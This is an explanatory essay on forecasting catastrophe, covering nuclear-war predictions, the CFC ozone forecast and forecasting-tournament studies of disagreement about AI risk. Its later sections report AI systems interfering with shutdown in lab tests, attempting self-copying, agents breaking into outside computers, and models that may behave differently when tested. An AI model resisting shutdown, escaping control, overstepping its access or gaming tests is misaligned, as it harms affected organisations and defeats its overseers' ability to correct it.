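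China tested its first bomb in 1964, so he was right about China. He was wrong about the several other states, since Israel was the only other possible case, and no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in an attack by 1970. Like Kennedy, he attached a condition to his forecast, but it excuses his errors less well, because the 1963 test ban was only partial, neither China nor France signed it, and the superpowers went on building weapons.

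Snow said that scientists knew the danger with "the certainty of statistical truth", because if enough countries make enough weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. In symbols, if each weapon has a chance p of exploding in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion in N weapon-years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This approaches certainty as N grows, as long as p is above zero and does not fall. But setting a deadline requires a figure for p, and Snow gave none. The world's stockpiles totaled roughly 350,000 weapon-years in the 1960s. For a 95% chance of an explosion in that decade, p would have had to be about 1 in 120,000. Nobody knew whether the true figure was higher or a thousand times lower, and it wasn't constant, because engineers were adding locks and safer detonators. American bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board in North Carolina in 1961, Spain in 1966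 and Greenland in 1968. In the last two crashes the conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

### Russell's odds

The philosopher Bertrand Russell told a London rally in October 1961 that his listeners would be lucky to be alive in a year. When a Playboy interviewer asked whether he wanted to revise this (*Bertrand Russell*, 1963), he replied that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century and, "speaking as a mathematician", put the odds at about three to one against survival.

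Russell did not derive the number mathematically. Odds of three to one against survival over the 37 years to 2000 amount to a risk of extinction of about 3.7% a year, and he did not explain why it should be 3.7% rather than 0.37%. He thought the most likely cause was a mistake, such as someone pressing the button because of a meteor on a radar screen. That is a forecast about how soldiers and officials behave under pressure, and he had no figure for it from physics or logic.

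Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, begins a list of failed predictions of doom with Russell's odds and concludes that we should be skeptical of warnings about AI. Russell's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because he left a 25% chance that we would survive, and events with that probability happen often. Someone who had put survival at 99% would have given about four times as much probability to what happened. That is a reason to trust the other forecaster more, but it would not be conclusive even if Bailey had picked his examples at random.

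Russell also moved too quickly from war to extinction. He estimated that a nuclear war would kill at least everyone in Western Europe and half the people in the United States and the Soviet Union, together about a sixth of humanity in 1963. He needed some further mechanism to explain how everyone else would die.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical essay, traces how the proposed mechanism of nuclear apocalypse changed. People first feared the explosions, then fallout that would poison the whole planet, and from the 1980s a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. On Palladium's account, people kept the conclusion and replaced the reasons. This is partly true, but scientists were also learning. The main evidence offered against nuclear winter is that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than models had predicted,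 but the researchers who tracked that smoke also saw sunlight heat it and lift it high into the stratosphere, as the theory requires. In any case, scientists worked out the theory almost forty years after Hiroshima, so even the people who knew most about the bomb in 1945 could not have listed all the physical effects of a nuclear war.

### What 81 years without nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession turns these 81 years into a risk of 1/(81 + 2), or 1.2%, for the coming year. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, we should count only years in which the event was possible, and a nuclear war needs two nuclear states. Counting from the Soviet test of 1949 gives 77 years and a risk of 1.3%, so the choice between the two starting years hardly matters.

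Over longer periods, the size of a "trial" matters more. If we treat the 81 years as 81 trials, the chance of a war in the next 81 years comes out at just under 50%. If we treat them as one long trial, it is one in three. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, fix this with a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T years without the event, the chance of no event in the next t years is

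1 / (1 + t/T)

This gives a probability of 1/82 for the coming year, again about 1.2%, and exactly 50% over the next 81 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when we already have good reason to think the event is rare.

Their warning matters a great deal for extinction. Since 1945 there has been no nuclear war, and so none that killed half of humanity or all of it. Laplace's rule therefore gives all three events the same probability, 1.2%, which can't be right unless every nuclear war would kill everybody. The rule is based only on how long we have gone without an event and includes no information about how the event would come about.

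We can learn more by asking how well different risks explain the record. Public estimates by the American government during the Cold War ran from 10% a year at the very beginning to 0.1% a year in the 1980s. If the risk were constant, the record would look like this:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
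| 1% | 44% | 52% |
| 3% | 8% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record of 81 years without nuclear war practically rules out a constant annual risk of 10%. It favours 1% over 3% by about five to one, so someone who thought those two figures equally likely in 1945 should now be about 84% confident in the lower one. But it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, even though an annual risk of 0.1% implies a 7% chance of nuclear war by 2100 and an annual risk of 1% implies a 52% chance.

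### Near misses

The risk was surely not constant. In the autumn of 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, the world came close to nuclear war. Martin's *Bertrand Russell's Role in the Cuban Missile Crisis* cites estimates from the time that such a war would have killed nearly all Americans. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even. A crisis with a one-in-three chance of war adds as much risk as forty years at 1% a year.

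False alarms of the kind Russell described also occurred. In October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong. *Interview with Alan Phillips on ending launch on warning* (Collins, 2003) discusses a list of 20 such mishaps, and a later dataset contains 60 incidents between 1945 and 2015.

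Some people conclude from these cases that the safeguards work, and others that we have been lucky. Counting the cases does not help much. Suppose there have been 60 incidents in 70 years and none has caused a nuclear war. Laplace's rule then gives the next incident a 1/62 chance of causing one. At that rate of incidents, the risk is about 1.4% a year, almost the same as before, because both calculations are based on there having been no nuclear war.

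The details of each incident are more informative. In 1983 Petrov reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, but another officer might have passed the warning on. His superiors might then have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. The incident is fairly reassuring if several independent checks still stood between the alarm and a launch, and frightening if only Petrov did. Historians can learn something about which was the case, so near misses are better evidence about the risk than another quiet year. But historians have to judge what particular people would have done, and they disagree.

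### If nobody is left to count

Learning from survival has a more basic problem, called an observation selection effect. If every nuclear war killed everybody, anyone who looked at the record would find no nuclear wars, however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about whether survival would then be evidence about the risk, and the strictest view is that it would not.

Most nuclear wars would leave people to record them. Russell's minimum war would have left five people in six, and Palladium argues that even a hundred million deaths would go into the history books while people rebuilt. So the correction should be partial, and we can estimate its size. Let r be the yearly risk of war and k the share of wars that leave nobody. Among the histories in which somebody is still around to look, the proportion with no war after 81 years is

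((1 − r) / (1 − kr))⁸¹

If one nuclear war in ten kills everybody, the chance that survivors would see a record without nuclear war is 48% for a yearly risk of 1% and 11% for a yearly risk of 3%. The record is then 4.4 times as likely under the lower risk, compared with 5.2 times if no nuclear war kills everybody. The ratio falls to 2.3 if half of all nuclear wars kill everybody, and to 1 if all of them do. For any plausible share, our survival is still decent evidence that nuclear war has not been very likely. It is much poorer evidence about wars that kill everybody, because nobody would be left to observe one.

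### From bombs to AI

The best political forecast about nuclear weapons was that other countries would catch up within a few years, and it applies fairly well to AI. Researchers have published much of the basic science, rival companies hire from the same pool of people, and no great power wants to be left behind. A forecaster can expect a race from these facts without knowing how advanced AI systems will behave. Arguments about scarce computer chips also resemble the earlier arguments about scarce uranium. But Franck and colleagues also predicted that the nuclear race would probably end in war, and so far that has been wrong. A forecaster who has good reasons to expect an AI race therefore needs further reasons to expect it to end in disaster.

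The methods physicists used to forecast the effects of nuclear weapons don't transfer well to AI. Frisch and Peierls could calculate the effects of a bomb five years before anyone built one, because an explosion depends on a few quantities that physicists can measure. Nobody has a comparable formula for how capable an AI system must be before it could overpower a society, or for what it would then do. AI researchers also can't check their forecasts the way the physicists proposed to. Frisch and Peierls suggested testing spheres of gradually increasing size and counting the neutrons that came out, since a sphere just below the critical size is safe. An AI system, unlike uranium, may recognise a test and behave differently.

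The record of survival helps even less. As far as we know, nobody has lived alongside an AI system that could end civilisation, so there are no years to count, and Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. That figure comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption. If such systems exist and decades pass safely, the selection effect will be stronger than it is for nuclear war, because forecasts of sudden AI catastrophe often concern events that leave no survivors. Smaller accidents would leave witnesses, and forecasters could learn from them as historians learn from the nuclear false alarms of 1960 and 1983.

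Frisch and Peierls's calculations covered only what a single bomb would do. Whether anyone would start a nuclear war depended on a few governments, their officers and their warning systems. Decades after physicists had measured the bomb's effects in hundreds of tests, published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war still differed by a factor of ten or more.

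## CFCs, the ozone layer and a forecast that was acted on

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. This is probably the most successful forecast of worldwide harm made from knowledge of one technology. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn and are not poisonous. The ozone layer is a part of the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, where ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

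### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Chemists had already found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, in roughly the total amount that industry had ever made, so hardly any seemed to be disappearing. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not react with the chemicals that clear many other gases from the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them up. Molina and Rowland could find only one important process that removes them. Over decades, CFC molecules drift up to heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, where harsher ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms.

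A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The second uses up a single oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

The amounts were easy to estimate. If factories release the same quantity every year and a molecule lasts 100 years on average, the air ends up holding 100 years' production. In the early 1970s it held about five years' production, and Molina and Rowland calculated that the molecules would last between 40 and 150 years. Even if production stopped growing, the amount in the air would therefore rise to roughly 10 to 30 times that level. CFCs would then supply chlorine about as fast as nature supplies nitrogen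 oxides, which chemists already knew were one of the main limits on ozone.

Molina and Rowland also saw that waiting for proof would lead to more damage. CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, so the damage would keep growing for some time after anyone first noticed it and last for decades after the releases stopped. They needed to assume nothing about society except that people would keep buying spray cans and refrigerators.

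### Four estimates and a hole

The size of the damage was much harder to calculate. According to Reason, Rowland and Molina forecast a loss of 7 to 13% of stratospheric ozone over the next hundred years. Then, over eight years, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual loss. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported both the second estimate and a British government report expressing doubt that such figures meant much.

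| Year of the Academy's report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed because they depended on dozens of reactions, which chemists kept measuring more accurately. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction was much faster than they had assumed, which raised the estimates because less of the chlorine would be tied up in harmless compounds. Later measurements lowered them again. According to Reason, by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase, since other gases that people release, such as methane, partly offset the effect of the chlorine.

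These revisions changed the expected harm to human health. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited an Academy figure of 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost. If cases rise in proportion to the loss, the Academy's four estimates imply from 24,000 to nearly 500,000 additional cases.

The Academy published its lowest estimate in February 1984. That October, British scientists at Halley, a research station in Antarctica, measured a loss of about 40% of the ozone overhead, which they reported in 1985. Satellite records showed that the loss covered the whole continent and had developed quickly. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists the lowest reading of each year in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The lowest reading fell from 194 in 1979 to 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

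None of the models had predicted this, because they included only reactions between gases. In most of the stratosphere, chlorine spends most of its time in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. But over Antarctica in winter, strong winds circle the pole and trap air that cools below about −78 °C, cold enough for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

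HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that reactions on these clouds caused the loss. Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974 that they left out reactions on particles because almost nothing was known about them.

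The forecast of slow decline was therefore right about the cause but missed an abrupt local effect. The Academy estimated an eventual worldwide average, so a 40% loss over one continent in one season does not strictly contradict its forecast. But governments used its estimates to judge how dangerous CFCs were, and those estimates had become more reassuring just as the hole was opening. The spread among the estimates did not indicate that such a loss was possible either, because the four calculations used different reaction rates but all left out the same process.

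### Acting before the proof

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, long before anyone found the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed while research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile to find out what caused it. The flights showed that chlorine monoxide rose sharply where ozone fell, and within a few years governments strengthened the treaty into a near-complete ban. The forecast was probably not the only reason they agreed to the treaty, since the negotiators also knew about the hole, though they were not yet certain what had caused it.

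Few people foresaw this response, and even some experts in the chemistry did not. Richard Stolarski had worked out independently in 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone. Decades later he told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well, and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". He could use his knowledge of CFCs to predict what would happen if people kept releasing them, but he could not use it to predict whether people would stop.

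### Scoring a forecast that people act on

Suppose a scientist says that a product has a 90% chance of causing great harm if nobody restricts it and a 5% chance if governments do. If governments restrict it and no harm follows, the scientist may have been right, but the outcome is no evidence for the 90% figure. The chance of a good outcome under restrictions is 95% whether or not the product was dangerous, so the outcome cannot distinguish a correct warning from a false alarm. Forecasters who were wrong can therefore always say that people heeded their warnings. Ehrlich could not, because he had said that famine would come whatever anyone did.

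Some of the CFC forecast's predictions can still be tested even though governments acted on it. Chemists could check whether CFCs reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there, and whether that chlorine destroys ozone. The forecast also implied that the ozone layer would slowly recover if CFC emissions stopped, and governments have largely stopped them. But estimating how much damage the treaty prevented requires calculating what would have happened without it.

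*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) did this with a computer model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. For instance, when there is less ozone, the stratosphere absorbs less sunlight and cools, which changes the winds that carry ozone. In the model, production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. This "world avoided" had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole became a year-round loss at both poles.

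*What would have happened to the ozone layer* finds a different pattern in the tropics, where ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero by 2058. It collapses because the air becomes cold enough for the kind of surface reactions that caused the Antarctic hole. Someone who watched only tropical ozone would have seen little change for about seventy years before it collapsed within five. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

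A calculation like this is far better than a guess because scientists can run such models with the real history of emissions and compare the results with measured ozone. But the model is least tested at chlorine levels that the atmosphere has never had, which are the levels that matter most here. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and *It's official*, a blog post about the study, notes that the simulation left out the extra warming they would have caused at the sea surface.

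The simulation also assumes that people would have kept increasing production for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. This is hard to believe, since the Antarctic hole alone was enough to alarm them. Newman and colleagues therefore estimated what CFCs would have done if nobody had ever responded. To estimate how much worse the world would be without the Montreal Protocol, we would also have to guess what governments would have done instead, which a model of the atmosphere cannot predict.

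### How the recovery is going

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

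A single year shows very little about the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The difference came mostly from the weather, because unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold in 2026. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. It peaked at 10.5 million square miles, so it would have been roughly 10 to 20% larger. The same report gives the 2070s as the expected time of recovery.

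Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for a more reliable sign of recovery than the size of the hole. They compared the pattern of ozone change across months and altitudes with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine. By 2018 the match was too close to attribute to natural variation, at 95% confidence, so the forecast passed about as good a test as it could get.

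Industry has been less predictable than the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

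### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The CFC forecast needed few causal steps. Once released, the gas rises, breaks up and destroys ozone, and none of these steps depends on a human decision. An AI system's effect on the fate of a civilisation, by contrast, depends on where companies use it, what governments allow and how everyone else adjusts. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to respond, the forecast would be closer to the CFC case because it would involve fewer social steps, though each remaining step might still be poorly understood.

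Chemists also understood most of the reactions involved. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone in the stratosphere as it does in a laboratory at the same temperature and pressure, so Molina and Rowland could use laboratory measurements for air that nobody had sampled. AI developers can measure what a system does in a test, but they have much less reason to expect it to do the same elsewhere. Nobody has measured rates for how quickly institutions adapt. Kinney contrasts climate science, which has models that people can run, with claims about AI catastrophe, which mostly lack them. The contrast applies just as well to ozone science. The Antarctic ozone hole surprised people who had good models, so a forecaster with worse models should expect to have left out more.

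Early signs were measurable too. Instruments could detect CFCs at less than one part in a billion before anyone knew they were harmful, and Swiss scientists had been recording ozone since 1926, so researchers had an agreed unit and a long baseline. People also measure AI systems' abilities and record accidents, which gives forecasters something to check. But nobody has an agreed unit for the harms people fear most, such as a gradual loss of human control.

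Finally, CFCs had few producers. In 1989, fifteen companies from around the world jointly sponsored a study of alternatives. With so few producers, forecasters could add up their output, and governments knew whom to regulate. AI comes closest to the CFC case here, because only a few companies train the most capable systems and even fewer make the chips. But anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it without the company that made it, so the number of developers puts no firm limit on the number of users. Chemical companies could also replace CFCs because customers wanted refrigerators that worked and didn't need the chlorine that damaged the ozone layer. The abilities that make an AI system dangerous, such as planning and writing software, may be the ones customers pay for, which would make a ban much harder to agree on.

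## Two studies of why people disagree about AI risk

People who disagree about AI catastrophe can at least find out where their reasoning diverges, although they have no equivalent of the reactions that chemists could remeasure when they disagreed about CFCs. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had forecasters with opposing views argue with each other for two months. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests had made on a popular podcast.

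### A tournament and its sequel

The institute first ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI and other dangers with "superforecasters", generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

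Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for concern. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues called it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

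Eleven sceptics took part, nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Many came on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

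The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined more narrowly than most writers do. Humanity had to go extinct, or else the world economy had to stay below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below a million, with either collapse lasting at least a million years. In 2022 the world economy was about a hundred times that size. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI would not count.

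| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Lowest and highest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% and 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still put the risk slightly lower than the least worried member of the concerned group did. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. These three had changed their minds about how society would respond, which is the part of the forecast that knowledge of AI helps with least.

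Such small shifts are not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way reported that anyone's beliefs had changed. Many of those scholars could also run an experiment together, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group had used. Someone can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating its strength, but these participants had certainly encountered the arguments.

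### Agreement about capability

The two groups hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "powerful AI", which does better than people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. If a catastrophe would require powerful AI, these figures imply that the typical sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.13% once such AI arrived, and the typical concerned participant put it at about 23%. Nearly all the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do and how the world would cope with it.

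At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below four on a ten-point scale. The groups' answers to this question were much closer together.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
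| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Both groups thought it quite likely that AI would eventually do severe harm, but the concerned expected it within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread the risk over many centuries. They disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people now have over other species. The median date was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "never", and some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

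On these answers, the groups differed more about speed than about direction. But some of the convergence came from widening the set of harms. Under the narrow definition, the concerned group's median estimate for this century was about 170 times the sceptics', and with the wider set it was less than five times as high. The sceptics thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everybody, including people in remote places, and much easier to make life worse. The difficulty of killing everybody can't fully explain the gap under the narrow definition, because the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

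Sceptics gave several reasons why powerful AI would take another 350 years to become dominant. Some expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag far behind software, or that AI would run short of useful training data. These are claims about the technology, so our imaginary expert who knows everything about AI could settle them. Other reasons concerned society. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

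### Long chains of argument

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned started from the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But for the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, while for the concerned it was that humanity would remain safe alongside something more intelligent.

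The two groups also reasoned in opposite directions. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong: someone builds a superintelligent system, it has harmful goals, people fail to notice or stop it, and it kills everyone. Several concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right. Suppose there are six steps, each with a 50% chance, so the chance of all six happening is about 1.6%. That is the chance of catastrophe if the steps are failures, but it is the chance of survival if they are safeguards that must all hold, which makes catastrophe about 98% likely.

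Both lists use the same arithmetic, so choosing between them requires an argument that one safeguard would be enough to save us, or that one failure would be enough to doom us. Simple multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same carelessness makes several of them likely to fail together, the sceptics' product is too low. Likewise, the concerned participants' product for survival is too low if a government that handles one safeguard well would handle the others well too.

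The groups gave very different weight to arguments of this kind. The sceptics had seen many plausible arguments turn out to be wrong, and they wanted evidence of AI systems actually behaving dangerously. The concerned thought theory was the best available guide to something without precedent. Each group knew that its own method sometimes fails. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say why people favour one method or the other, but suggested that professional training, personality and social incentives might all contribute.

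### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the main outcome. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and the organisers collected forecasts on the most promising. For each one, they asked forecasters how likely the event was and how their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would change if it happened. They then worked out what the estimate should be if the event did not happen from those two answers.

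Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that if it happens the risk is only 6.2%. Their risk if it doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because the two possibilities have to average out to what they believe now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Rosenberg and colleagues give this as an example of a good crux for a concerned participant. They compared it with a perfect crux, which would simply reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

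H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. When p is 25%, it is 0.562. Once the crux is resolved, it would have a 20% chance of being 0.232 and an 80% chance of being 0.608, for an average of 0.533. The crux would therefore remove about 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. For half the members of each group, the best question anyone found was at least about that good, but they would learn most of what they wanted to know only after 2030.

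The questions people argue about most in public were often poor cruxes. Three of them made no difference to the median member of either group: whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests before companies released AI systems, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles without help. On some questions about capability, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned did. They gave it a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, by the organisers' standard, while the concerned gave it 10%. If AI met that standard, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would barely change, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

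Evidence can also be important even when people disagree about what it means. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

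The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems, then called ARC Evals) or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

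Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers reported these abilities, the sceptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If testers did not, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. The absence of such a report was more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point. Most of the convergence would come from concerned people lowering their forecasts after several years without alarming evidence.

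Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing people they trusted change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecasts. They would pay more attention if superforecasters became worried.

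These answers deserve some caution because the project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed, and because people may be bad at predicting how they would react to news. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the risk of catastrophe would be 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%. The concerned participants also expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because of the political reaction to GPT-4.

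### How the forecasts have held up

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and on four about AI test results, both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected this in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute found that, across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

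The difference in dates has since narrowed. In 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, both groups' median date was around 2050, with the superforecasters' slightly earlier. These were different people answering a different question, so we can't measure the change directly, but superforecasters no longer look like the group that expects AI to progress slowly.

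There is also new evidence about dangerous capabilities. In 2025, testers found that leading AI systems could complete many of the steps involved in copying themselves to other computers, and that some would interfere with attempts to switch them off in artificial laboratory settings. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers, with hundreds of agents taking part in one case.

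These incidents do not settle the crux, which requires a testing body to conclude that AI systems have all three abilities. An agent that can break into a computer may not be able to survive there while people try to remove it, and as far as is publicly known, the companies could stop their agents once they understood what was happening. Still, the sceptics' estimate of 1% now looks too low. They had asked for demonstrations rather than theory, and there have been some well before 2030.

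The reaction to the incidents is also evidence, and it partly supports each group. Companies paused some training and tightened controls, much as sceptics had said people would when they saw danger. They then built and released more capable systems, as many concerned participants would have predicted.

### From capability to outcomes

Should we trust people's forecasts of catastrophe more if they were right about capability? Rosenberg and colleagues raise a similar question about the forecasts for 2030 and leave it open. When the institute scored the tournament, it found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and how worried they were about the long run, so the scores do little to answer the question.

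The answer depends partly on why a forecaster's estimate was low. If a sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 0.12% chance, raising the 90% to 100% would raise the chance of catastrophe only to about 0.13%. Evidence that powerful AI is coming sooner would hardly change this sceptic's estimate of catastrophe if they think that such AI would be fairly harmless or that people would control it.

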